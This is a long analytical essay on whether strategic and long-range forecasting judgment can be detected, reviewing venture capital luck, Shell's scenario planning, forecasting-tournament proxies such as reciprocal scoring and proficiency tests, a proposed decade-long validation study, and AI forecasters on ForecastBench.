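Persistent results don't prove skill, because one lucky success can make the next more likely. In venture capital, a lucky success can build a firm's reputation, and founders who can choose their investors often prefer a famous firm because its name helps them attract staff and customers. David Hsu found in *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (2004) that founders were about three times as likely to accept an offer from a firm with a high reputation, and that such firms paid 10% to 14% less for shares.

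In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (2020), Ramana Nanda, Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson counted how many of each venture capital firm's first ten investments went public, which is usually the most profitable outcome. Each additional success predicted a success rate up to 8% higher on the firm's later investments.

Firms' early success came largely from investing in the right industries and places at the right time, but firms that had done this once were not especially likely to do it again. Firms with early successes did go on to invest at later stages, when a company is less likely to fail, and alongside larger groups of other investors. This suggests that their advantage came from the access to better deals that success had given them.

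Early luck could considerably affect later results even if nobody had any skill. Suppose two equally able firms each make ten investments with a 20% chance of success. One is lucky and has four successes, while the other has one. If each extra success raises a firm's later success rate by 8%, the lucky firm will then succeed about 24% more often than the other, with perhaps 12 successes in its next 50 investments to the other's 10. Someone comparing their records would see that the same firm did better both times and might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that it was better at choosing companies.

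The advantage also faded with time in Nanda and colleagues' data. That fits a lucky start whose effects wear off better than a permanent difference in ability, though a skilled firm could also lose its lead as rivals copied it.

A client choosing a fund may not care whether the firm gets better deals through insight or fame, since they earn money either way, but the difference matters a great deal when assessing the partners' strategic judgment. Choosing the right industry at the right time is the part of the job that most resembles strategy, and Nanda and his colleagues found no lasting ability to do it.

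Other research leaves more room for individual skill. In *Is a VC Partnership Greater Than the Sum of Its Partners?* (2015), Michael Ewens and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf followed investors who moved between firms and estimated that the individual partner explained two to five times as much of an investment's performance as the firm did. This suggests that a firm's reputation doesn't fully explain its partners' results. But a partner who backed a famous company keeps that reputation after changing firms, so founders may still offer better deals to partners who were once lucky. A cleaner test would have many investors judge the same companies before any of them could invest, so that reputation couldn't affect which companies they saw.

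## Does scenario planning lead to better decisions?

An organisation that can't tell which of its people have the best long-range judgment may still improve everyone's judgment by changing how they make decisions. Scenario planning is the best-known way to do this. Planners work out several contrasting futures and test their plans against each one, usually without estimating how likely each future is. By 1981, 38% of the 1,000 largest American companies said they used it (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*).

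The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a decision and a date, such as whether to build an oil refinery that will run for the next 20 years.
2. List the forces that could affect the result, such as economic growth, taxes and rival fuels.
3. Separate what is already settled from what is still uncertain. After heavy rain in the upper Ganges, for example, a flood downstream is only a matter of days.
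4. Take the two most important uncertainties and combine their extremes to get four futures. Then write a story about how each one could come about.
5. Test each plan in every future, and look for one that does reasonably well in all of them.

Suppose an oil company can build a large refinery, or a small one that it can extend later. To keep things simple, there are only two futures, and the figures are profits in millions of dollars:

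| Plan | Demand keeps growing | Oil shock |
|---|---|---|
| Large refinery | +100 | −80 |
| Small refinery | +40 | +10 |

Managers who had only a forecast of growing demand would build the large refinery. Working through the second future shows them how much they could lose, and may prompt someone to suggest a small refinery in the first place. Scenario planning could improve a decision this way without predicting anything.

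### What did Shell foresee?

Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, which is famous for having been ready for the 1973 oil shock. That October, Arab producers cut exports during a war with Israel, and by January oil cost about $11 a barrel, nearly four times as much as before.

Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work, described it in *Scenarios* (1985). An internal study looking ahead to the year 2000 had concluded that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers. This cast doubt on the forecasts behind Shell's plans, so the company began experimenting with scenarios in 1971. The first four combined obvious uncertainties, such as economic growth and the taxes that oil-producing countries would charge, and managers found them useless for making decisions.

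Wack's team then asked what each producing country would want. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would begin to shrink within about five years, so it would prefer higher prices to higher output. The team concluded that no country had both ample reserves and a use for much more revenue.

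In September 1972 they presented six scenarios. Three included a disruption of supplies in 1975, when producers and oil companies were due to renegotiate an agreement. The other three had no disruption, and were included mainly to show managers how unlikely that was. One of these required "three miracles": large discoveries in every region at once, producers who would pump as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident while there was no spare capacity.

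Shell's planners showed good foresight about what would happen and why, but the disruption came two years earlier than they expected and the price rose much further. Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, reviews Shell's internal documents in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). The highest price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. In May, the planners described a shock that would threaten the industrial world, but they called it "an extreme assumption".

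Wack admits that no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. The next year he tried to address managers' concerns, for example by telling refiners that theirs was about to become a slow-growing business. He thinks this worked much better, but adds that the oil shock of October 1973 convinced anyone who still had doubts. Shell also let its national companies make more of their own decisions, because the shock would affect each country differently, and Wack believes this helped Shell adjust faster.

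By 1973 the planners had ruled out any future without a disruption and treated a rapid price rise as certain. Their great success was therefore a forecast, based on their study of what the producers wanted. The scenarios may have helped mainly by getting managers to take the forecast seriously.

The scenarios also contributed to a bad investment. A 1971 scenario described a large shift to coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of an American nuclear business. It sold its share back in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. Shell's former head of planning said the scenario team's work had "resulted directly" in the company's coal and nuclear investments. An assessment that credits the scenarios with preparing Shell for the 1973 oil shock should also count this investment against them.

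Accounts of later events conflict. The magazine strategy+business says scenario planning alerted Shell's directors to the price shock of 1979 and the collapse of 1986. Jefferson says that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland took too little notice of the risks before the 1979 shock and prepared too late for the 1986 collapse. In 1976 Jefferson had a hunch that the Shah of Iran would fall, but only one member of the team agreed. A scenario document from June 1978 did mention a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran, which could be counted as a warning, but a company that writes down many possible futures can usually find one afterwards that resembles what happened. Jefferson has his own reputation to defend, though he cites documents that historians could check.

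Some of his best examples are investments Shell didn't make. In 1981 senior managers wanted a case for expanding the company's refineries, and he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to talk them out of it. Oil prices collapsed a few years later. But nobody knows what Shell would have done without scenarios, or how many other companies used them and were still unprepared.

### Do companies that use it earn more?

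Comparing many companies should be more informative than studying one famous case. *Does scenario planning affect performance?* (Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis, 2001) made such a comparison and linked scenario planning to faster growth, higher profits and higher returns on capital. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger companies may be more likely to take up scenario planning, so their success may have come before the planning.

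Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, tried to avoid this problem by waiting seven years. In late 2008 they asked managers at large European firms how their firms watched for change and how complex and volatile their markets were. They invited 467 firms and got usable answers from 83. They called a firm "vigilant" if its practices matched its needs, "neurotic" if it did more than it needed to, and "vulnerable" or "in danger" if it did less.

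Rohrbeck and Kum found 2015 profit data for 70 of the firms. Vigilant firms had a profitability of 16%, compared with an average of 12%. Among the 42 firms listed on a stock exchange, the vigilant ones had grown in market value by 75% since 2008, compared with an average of 25%. They describe these as advantages of 33% and 200%. The 200% compares growth rates, and a company that grows by 75% instead of 25% ends up worth only 40% more (1.75/1.25).

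In 2008, the most profitable firms in each industry were less well prepared than the least profitable ones, so the vigilant firms didn't simply start out ahead. Between 2008 and 2015, 40% of vigilant firms rose to a higher profit group within their industry, compared with 9% of the rest. But firms near the bottom have more room to rise, and if bad luck helped to put them there, they will tend to recover whatever they do. Differences in starting position could explain much of the movement, though not why vigilant firms ended up above average. The study also began during a financial crisis, when many firms' results and share prices were far from normal.

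The sample is very small, since Rohrbeck and Kum equate 5% of the vigilant firms with one firm, which implies only about 20 vigilant firms. They also counted any difference above 15% as significant, instead of calculating how often chance would produce it. Of the firms with the best profits for their industry in 2015, 63% had been vigilant, compared with 24% of those with the worst. If each group contained about 14 firms, a fifth of the sample, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 15 points about a third of the time, but a gap as large as the observed 39 points only a few per cent of the time.

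Even if the link is real, it may have little to do with scenarios. The questionnaire had 35 items on foresight practices, including whether staff shared information freely and whether the company rewarded people for noticing change. A well-managed company might do these things and also earn good profits for other reasons. Rohrbeck and Kum looked for causes in interviews and public sources, but only among firms that fitted the pattern they expected. Researchers with more than 20,000 annual results still disagree about whether chief executives affect profits, so data on 70 firms can't show that a company would earn a third more by planning better.

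### How scenarios change people's judgment

Two early experiments, both summarised by Phadnis and colleagues, tested how scenarios affect people's confidence in their judgments and got opposite results. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked business students to give ranges for quantities such as a company's market share. Their ranges were wider after they used scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology students for fifty-year forecasts of things like the murder rate in Chicago. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students were more familiar with their subject. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

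In a third experiment, by Meissner and Wulf in 2013, scenarios made students less susceptible to framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded another way. The students also rated their decisions as better, but this is weak evidence because people who have just worked through a demanding method have a reason to think it was worthwhile.

Phadnis and his co-authors held three workshops in which transport executives, government planners and other experts judged real investments in American ports, roads and railways, looking 30 years ahead. The researchers randomly assigned each expert one scenario to discuss for a morning. The experts then saw all the scenarios and compared their conclusions.

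In the second workshop, 69% of judgments had changed by the end of the day, but average confidence was 81% both before and after.

People who considered a single scenario tended to shift their views towards investments that suited it. When experts in that workshop changed their minds about an investment, they became more favourable 63% of the time if their group had found it useful in its scenario, and 31% of the time if the group had found it wasteful. Scenarios were assigned at random, so they gave experts no information about which future was more likely, but they still affected what experts recommended for the real future. Part of this result is circular, because the experts' own votes determined which investments counted as useful. The discussions may also have revealed real advantages and drawbacks of the investments.

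Experts were more willing to keep their options open after seeing several scenarios. In the third workshop, 27 of them chose strategies for 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of choices that committed to specific projects, the least flexible strategy, fell from 65% to 50%. But there was no control group, and the questionnaire indicated which strategies were more flexible. After a day of discussing uncertainty, some experts may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. Whether the flexibility was worthwhile won't be clear until the 2040s.

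Another study, *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, found that scenario planning did not significantly change participants' views of their organisation's agility.

### When imagining more futures makes forecasts worse

The main evidence against scenario planning comes from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. He had experts imagine detailed futures for Canada and Japan and estimate the probability of each. As they considered more possibilities in more detail, their estimates rose, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%.

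Suppose an expert thinks a country has a 20% chance of breaking up. She then imagines four ways it could break up and four ways it could stay united, and estimates the chance of each:

| Outcome | First estimate | Sum of the four detailed estimates | Scaled to total 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays united | 80% | 25 + 25 + 20 + 20 = 90% | 67% |
| Breaks up | 20% | 15 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 45% | 33% |
| Total | 100% | 135% | 100% |

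Once a forecaster has pictured a way for a country to break up, that scenario seems too believable for her to give it less than a 10% chance. Scaling her estimates back makes them consistent, but she now puts the chance of a breakup at 33% instead of 20%, even though she has learned nothing new about the country.

Adding details to a story makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, give the example of a war between the United States and China. People might think a war that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war that starts for any reason, but it can't be, because the second possibility includes the first.

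Foxes, the flexible thinkers who did best in most of Tetlock's research, were the most affected. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) calls this "a fascinating exception" to the main finding of Tetlock's book. Foxes can easily see how each scenario might come true, so they give all of them some weight, while hedgehogs dismiss scenarios that contradict their big idea. Scenario exercises could therefore do the most harm to the judgment of people who usually forecast best.

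Overconfident people have more to gain from considering other futures, but they may also be the hardest to influence. In the first two workshops run by Phadnis and his co-authors, one scenario changed only 36% of the judgments that experts had been most certain about, compared with about 75% of the rest. This is partly because a judgment already at the top of the confidence scale can't become more certain.

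### Can planners combine scenarios with forecasts?

Supporters of scenario planning can reply that Tetlock's experts were using scenarios for the wrong purpose. Shell's version "has never really been about predicting the future", according to Harvard Business Review (2013). On this view, a scenario that never happens is still useful if it gets managers to prepare for something they would otherwise have ignored.

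But preparing costs money, so managers still have to judge what is worth preparing for. In the refinery example, the small refinery is the better choice if the chance of an oil shock is above 40%. The managers don't need an exact forecast, but they do need to judge whether the chance is above that figure. If the true chance is 30% and a vivid story makes it feel like 50%, they will build the wrong refinery, whether or not anyone writes down a number.

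Scoblic and Tetlock propose attaching short-range forecasting questions to each scenario. Their example uses four scenarios that RAND published in 2020 for China's position in about 2050, ranging from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". For "Triumphant China", they suggest asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. If forecasts on many such questions moved in the same direction, the United States could start adjusting its strategy long before 2050.

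Short-range questions that reveal much about a distant future are hard to find. Suppose planners gave each of the four scenarios a 25% chance, and thought China's economy had a 5% chance of growing by more than 10% in 2023 if the country was on its way to triumph and a 1% chance otherwise. The economy actually grew by about 5%, which should lower the chance of "Triumphant China" only from 25% to 24%. The planners would also have to guess how strongly growth in 2023 was connected to China's position in 2050, and nobody can check that guess for decades.

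The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, tried a simplified version of the proposal. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes three scenarios for 2025. In two, tensions between the United States and China have risen, with the AI industry booming in one and declining in the other. In the third, tensions have eased and the AI industry is booming.

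The project had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mainly graduate students, who predicted things like trade, visas and defence contracts. The researchers compared each prediction with a projection of the past trend, then divided the difference by the width of the projection's 95% range. The forecasters expected trade between the United States and China to reach $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the trend. The range was $156 billion wide, so trade scored 0.9. The researchers averaged this with three other measures, including American public opinion of China, to get a score of 0.6 for rising tensions. They concluded that the two scenarios with rising tensions were the most likely.

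By 2025 tensions had risen and the AI industry was booming. But the trade forecast, one of the main signs pointing to the right scenario, was badly wrong. The two countries traded more than $650 billion of goods in 2021, slightly more than the trend implied. The test was also easy, because tensions rose in two of the three scenarios. Page and colleagues did not test whether officials who saw the forecasts made better decisions.

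## Can the skill be detected before the outcomes arrive?

An organisation that has to choose a strategist this year can't wait ten years to see whose judgments prove right. It needs a proxy measure, something it can observe now and use in place of the long-run outcome.

Most research on such measures comes from forecasting tournaments, whose organisers also want to find talented people quickly. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, compared many possible signs of skill among 515 members of the Good Judgment Project who forecast alone. They split each person's questions into two random halves and checked whether measures from one half went with accuracy on the other. Traits such as intelligence came from separate tests. Here a higher number means a stronger link with accuracy:

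| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd's forecasts | 0.60 |
| Closeness to the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Intelligence tests | 0.27 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Active open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Thinking like a fox | 0.08 |
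| Rating oneself an expert | 0.00 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.13 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.60 means that when two people are compared, the one with the better proxy score is more accurate about 70% of the time. This falls to 59% at a correlation of 0.27 and 53% at 0.10. Half of the questions closed within 81 days, so these correlations don't show how well the proxies would predict accuracy over a decade.

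### Early scores and a one-hour test

Past accuracy is the best predictor in the table, but it takes time to collect. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) argue in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* that a better scoring method can shorten the search. Another approach, borrowed from exam design, gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, these weighted scores were steadier than ordinary ones, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two halves of the data. But they correlated at only 0.22 with ordinary accuracy on the other half, so they may measure something slightly different.

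A team led by Mark Himmelstein at the Forecasting Research Institute has developed a one-hour test of forecasting skill. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, scores on the test explain 75% of the variation in people's accuracy on a wide range of events. The top 20% of test takers forecast about as well as known superforecasters. However, a third of the superforecasters who took the test scored below the 75th percentile, so a pass mark there would have excluded them.

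The test combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. One task checks whether people treat 9 in 100 as more likely than 1 in 10 because nine is bigger than one. Another checks how well they revise a probability given new evidence. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, explains that people answer the forecasting questions with five increasing numbers that describe the range of likely values. Examiners have to wait a month or more to score these answers. A newsletter article about an earlier version, *the forecasting proficiency test*, reports that the reasoning tasks alone explained about 40% of the variation. That version was also better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best, which makes it more useful for rejecting candidates than for choosing a head of strategy.

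People could prepare for the reasoning tasks, though nobody can memorise the answer to a question about next month. The weakness of early scoring is that it can reward gambling. Suppose 50 equally good forecasters each give a 60% chance to the same ten unrelated events, and only the one with the best score gets a job. With ties broken at random, each has a 2% chance of getting it. A forecaster who instead says 100% every time will have a worse expected score, but will beat all the others if at least nine of the events happen, which has a probability of about 5%.

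### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Closeness to the crowd was the best measure in the table that doesn't require any outcomes. Himmelstein (2021) illustrates how to calculate it with a forecast about when he would finish his dissertation. He gives a 15% chance of finishing by the end of 2022, and a crowd of experts gives 25%. Treating the crowd's figure as the truth, his expected Brier score is:

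0.25 × (0.15 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.15 − 0)² = 0.198

If he had said 25%, the same as the crowd, his score would have been 0.188, the lowest possible. His actual score is higher by 0.10², the square of the gap between his forecast and the crowd's, so this method ranks people by how closely they agree with the crowd.

Comparing forecasters with a crowd can detect skill before the outcomes arrive because the crowd's forecast is often a less noisy standard than a single outcome. Suppose the true chance of an event is 30%. The outcome counts as either 0 or 1, and its average squared distance from 0.3 is 0.21. A crowd forecast of 40% is wrong, but its squared distance from 0.3 is only 0.01. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* tested this idea with 894 people and found that comparing them with their peers measured skill more efficiently than comparing them with outcomes.

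In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues adapt the method to questions that nobody can answer for decades, if ever. They divide forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and pay each person for predicting the other group's median forecast.

Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all write zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all do careful modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case, anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, their best strategy is to do it too.

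This reasoning assumes that careful people will reach the same answer. But superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament on existential risk still disagreed after months of debate, so the assumption is least safe for questions like these, where the method would be most useful.

Karger and colleagues tested whether a prize for predicting superforecasters' answers leads people to forecast accurately. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. One group could win a prize for the most accurate forecasts, a second could win one for best predicting superforecasters' answers, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the groups' median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. On a second measure, which used people's whole range of estimates, the first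 group did slightly better than the second.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that the participants may have assumed superforecasters would be close to the truth. If so, the experiment would show little about what happens when skilled forecasters predict each other. Skilled forecasters may also be better at colluding. Karger and colleagues suggest hiding who is on which team and using more than two teams.

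They also tried the method with two teams of a dozen strong forecasters in August 2020. The teams estimated how many lives 13 policies, including mask mandates and school closures, would save during the pandemic. Their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83, but the teams could agree and still be wrong. Their combined median forecast for American COVID-19 deaths in 2021 was about 110,000, and the country recorded nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of that year. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

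The most serious danger is that the method rewards conformity, so a strategist who sees a major change before anyone else will score badly until it arrives. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Someone who said 50% would have looked like a poor forecaster, with a squared gap of 0.23 from the superforecasters' forecast. Once AI succeeded, that person's Brier score would have been 0.25, better than the 0.95 for a forecast of 2.3%.

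Karger and colleagues point out that large teams give people a reason to use unusual information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a foreign-language article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But a strategist's advantage may come from how they interpret facts that everyone has, and more people won't help if they all interpret those facts the same way.

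The 2022 tournament also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper suggests people who gave lower estimates understood their opponents better. But people often assume others think as they do, and most participants gave low estimates, so someone who also gave a low one could have predicted theirs without understanding anyone's arguments.

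### Do a person's forecasts fit together?

An observer can check a forecaster's answers for logical consistency on the day they are given. By the formula given earlier, a steady 1% yearly risk of war becomes 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. Someone who gives 1% a year but only 10% for the century needs to explain why they expect the danger to fall.

Some combinations are wrong whatever the explanation. Suppose a forecaster gives war a 20% chance within ten years and a 15% chance within 25 years. Any war in the first ten years also happens within 25, so the second number can't be lower than the first. Replacing both with 17.5% improves the average Brier score in every possible case:

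| What happens | Score with 20% and 15% | Score with 17.5% for both |
|---|---|---|
| War within ten years | 0.6813 | 0.6806 |
| War after ten years but within 25 | 0.3813 | 0.3556 |
| No war within 25 years | 0.0313 | 0.0306 |

No other proxy offers this kind of certainty, but the improvement is small. Fixing the contradiction doesn't reveal whether the real chance is 2% or 60%.

Consistency also seems to be a sign of broader skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite a study of 11 political, economic and health questions in which an 18-item consistency test correlated at 0.50 with accuracy, and a nine-item version at 0.39. Participants forecast each event five times at three-week intervals, so the horizon was only a few months. The 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders provide no similar support, because specialists were not reliably more consistent over time than other people.

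Consistency is the easiest proxy to fake once people know it is being measured. A spreadsheet can make someone's forecasts fit together perfectly, and a person with one mistaken theory may be more consistent than someone weighing several good ones. Assessors would learn more by spreading related questions over several weeks, so that people couldn't easily adjust one answer to fit another.

### Worlds that can be rerun

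The measures so far mostly test forecasting. Simulations can also test whether someone knows what different actions would cause, which we can never fully learn from real history.

The adviser mentioned earlier thought a treaty would cut the chance of war from 60% to 10%, while a colleague thought it would make no difference. In a simulated world, researchers could run the same situation 1,000 times with the treaty and 1,000 times without it. If war broke out in 120 of the runs with the treaty and 550 of the runs without it, the treaty would have reduced the risk by 43 percentage points, give or take about four, and the adviser would have been closer to the truth. Researchers could also let both of them choose policies and compare the results over many runs.

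IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, used simulations in a programme called FOCUS. The programme's description, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, notes that there had been little research into whether the lessons people draw from past failures are correct. An analyst might conclude that checking assumptions would have prevented an intelligence failure, but nobody can go back and test that. So IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, including a strategy game. IARPA wanted to find better methods of counterfactual forecasting, not to identify talented strategists.

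*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses a similar design to test AI systems. Forecasters receive a report on the state of play in Freeciv, a game modelled on Civilization, and predict what will happen next. The game then continues, and the researchers score the forecasts. Long periods of game time pass quickly in real time, and rare events can happen often enough to study.

Nobody appears to have shown that people who do well in a simulation make better real judgments five or ten years ahead, and this is the weak point of using simulations as a test. Karger and colleagues mention that superforecasters have been well calibrated when predicting simulations of complex social systems, which suggests that some skill carries over, but those forecasters had already proved themselves on real events lasting months.

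Experienced players could also do well because they know the game's rules or the habits of its computer-controlled rivals. Business simulations, which researchers also use to test AI systems, have the same problem. Changing the rules between rounds would help, because a player who adapted quickly would have shown more than practice. But, as with war games, the rules would still reflect the designers' assumptions.

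### Thinking styles and mental models

Assessors could also examine how people think. Thinking like a fox correlated with calibration at 0.35 among the experts in Tetlock's first large study, but it had almost no correlation with accuracy in the later tournament. Thinking style may matter more over long horizons, where forecasters can't rely on daily news. This is a guess, because the two studies also involved different people and measured accuracy differently.

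People's written explanations can also offer evidence of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite research in which forecasters who compared a question with similar past cases tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.32 in two samples. Those who wrote more about the future tended to be less accurate. But candidates who knew this could add a paragraph about past cases or have a language model write one.

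Management researchers study "mental representations", the simplified pictures of a business that people use when making decisions. Heshmati and Csaszar (2024), in *Learning Strategic Representations*, studied MBA students before and after a core strategy course. The students made better strategic decisions in business cases after the course and paid more attention to competition and the wider industry. This suggests people can learn to consider more of what matters. But a candidate who mentions rivals and suppliers may simply have taken such a course, and classroom cases can't show whether the improvement would lead to better results years later.

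Foresight can get worse with experience. Peterson and Wu (2021), in *Entrepreneurial Learning and Strategic Foresight*, followed 314 entrepreneurs through 722 crowdfunded projects. With each project, the entrepreneurs missed their own predicted delivery date by nearly six weeks more than on the one before. They had learned ways to improve their products, so they attempted more complicated designs, whose parts affected each other in ways they didn't foresee.

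An investor who expected experienced founders to give more reliable delivery dates would have been wrong. But the entrepreneurs may not have become worse at judging equally difficult projects, and a late but better product may have been worth the delay. The study covers delivery times rather than strategic results, so it is only indirect evidence about long-horizon judgment.

### Does success in a related field count?

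Organisations that lack a direct measure often rely on reputation, though the evidence for doing so is poor. Among Tetlock's experts, those whom governments, businesses and the media consulted more often were more overconfident (a correlation of 0.33). Atanasov and Himmelstein cite one study in which scientists with more citations predicted the results of clinical trials no better than others, and a second that found they had a small advantage. Doctors who had worked on a trial were no better than independent observers at predicting its result.

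Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, applied a similar argument to his own field in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* (2025). People who hear him speak about his research often ask whether it will help make AI safe, and he thinks they take his answers too seriously. Researchers can run an experiment and soon learn that an idea was wrong. They get much less feedback on questions about how AI will affect the world, which also require knowledge of subjects such as politics and economics. Nanda concludes that good research is only weak evidence of good strategic judgment.

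A defender of successful researchers could fairly reply that choosing a research direction is itself a strategic bet, and that someone who repeatedly starts work on important problems before they become popular has shown more than technical ability. But this supports judging researchers by which problems they chose and when, rather than by their publication count or fame. Even then, an early success may have made the later ones easier, as with venture capital firms.

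Another reply is that people have to trust somebody, and weak evidence is better than none. Suppose research ability and strategic judgment correlate at 0.3. On average, the top 1% of researchers would then be better strategists than about 79% of their colleagues, but any one of them would have about a 20% chance of being a worse strategist than the average researcher. A correlation this weak is a reason to listen to successful researchers, but not to let them settle a strategic question.

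Reputation is also easy to manipulate. People can attract attention with bold predictions long before anyone can check them, and they may avoid unpopular judgments to protect their standing. An assessor who relies on respected colleagues' opinions may therefore find the same conformity as in reciprocal scoring.

### A study that could supply the missing link

None of these proxies has been shown to correlate with strategic results ten or more years later. The nearest evidence comes from Tetlock's first large study. Experts who did better on short-range questions also tended to do better on long-range ones, which were often about five years ahead. The correlation was 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. But the experts brought the same worldview to both sets of questions, so some of their errors were probably related. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no connection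 with beliefs about risk by 2100.

If closeness to the crowd correlates at 0.60 with short-range accuracy, and short-range accuracy correlates at 0.44 with long-range accuracy, the correlation between closeness to the crowd and long-range accuracy could be anywhere from −0.45 to 0.98. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.26, but that is correct only if short-range accuracy fully explains the connection between the other two. Since the correlation could be negative, a measure that finds good short-range forecasters could select people who are worse than average over ten years, for instance because it rejects anyone who expects a major change.

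To test this directly, researchers could recruit 1,000 people, 250 each from tournament forecasters, subject specialists, people who make strategic decisions in government or business, and educated members of the public. They should include people who score badly on the proxies, because a study of only excellent candidates would make a useful measure look worthless. Intelligence would similarly seem unimportant in a tournament open only to people with an IQ above 140.

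In the first year, all participants would take the proficiency test, predict other people's forecasts, answer related questions weeks apart and play a simulation with changing rules. The researchers would also record their thinking styles, experience and reputation, and would seal these scores before the long-range results arrived.

Participants would then answer 100 questions at each of five horizons: one, three, five, ten and 25 years. The questions should cover ten unrelated fields, such as energy, disease, borders and company survival. Asking about the same quantities at every horizon would separate the effect of a longer horizon from the effect of harder questions. The researchers should draw the questions at random from a long list, so that neither sceptics nor supporters can pick questions that favour their view.

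Some questions should be about the effects of actions. Participants could predict the ten-year results of randomised trials that are just beginning, such as whether a training programme will raise people's incomes. Because chance decides who receives the programme, these trials can show what effect it had. Predicting trial results would not test how well someone anticipates an opponent, so the simulation would still be needed. Panels could also assess participants' advice on real strategic decisions without knowing who wrote it.

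The choice of fields affects how many people the study needs, because it affects how strongly errors on different questions correlate. Suppose luck on a ten-year question varies 32 times as much as skill, twice the ratio in the Good Judgment Project, and a proxy has a true correlation of 0.3 with long-range forecasting skill. If errors on any two questions correlate at 0.05, the ten-year scores will have a reliability of about 0.34, and the observed correlation will be about 0.18. The study would need about 390 people for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, after allowing for tests of six proxies. If the errors correlate at 0.2, it would need about 1,000.

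Participants wouldn't have to stay in touch for ten years, because their forecasts would already be on file. The larger risk is that a few surprises determine the results. If AI advances faster than most people expect, any proxy that favours technological optimists will seem to work, however many participants there are. The analysis should check whether each proxy works in most of the ten fields, and whether it still works when any one field is left out.

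The main test of a proxy should be whether it predicts how far people's forecasts beat simple rules, such as assuming no change or a continuing trend. Researchers should also check whether adding the proxy improves predictions based on people's one-year accuracy, which would be easier to measure. Sceptics and supporters should bet on the results in advance, as Tetlock and colleagues proposed.

A partial version could start now by giving the proficiency test to participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Researchers could then compare their scores with their eight-year accuracy when the next questions resolve in 2030. The full study, if it began in 2027, would produce ten-year results in 2037. It should add a second group five years after the first, because a proxy that worked only for the first group might have identified people whose worldview suited that decade.

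## Could AI systems be trained or selected for strategic judgment?

AI systems are easier to study than people. They can answer thousands of questions in a day, and developers can copy them, rerun them and train them to answer differently. These advantages matter only if developers can reward something that reflects good strategy, not just good guesses about next month.

### How well do AI systems forecast?

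The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Half of its questions are about figures a program can look up, such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many of these "market questions" are about one-off events.

The best AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The leading entry, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then compares their reasoning and produces a final probability. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on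 market questions.

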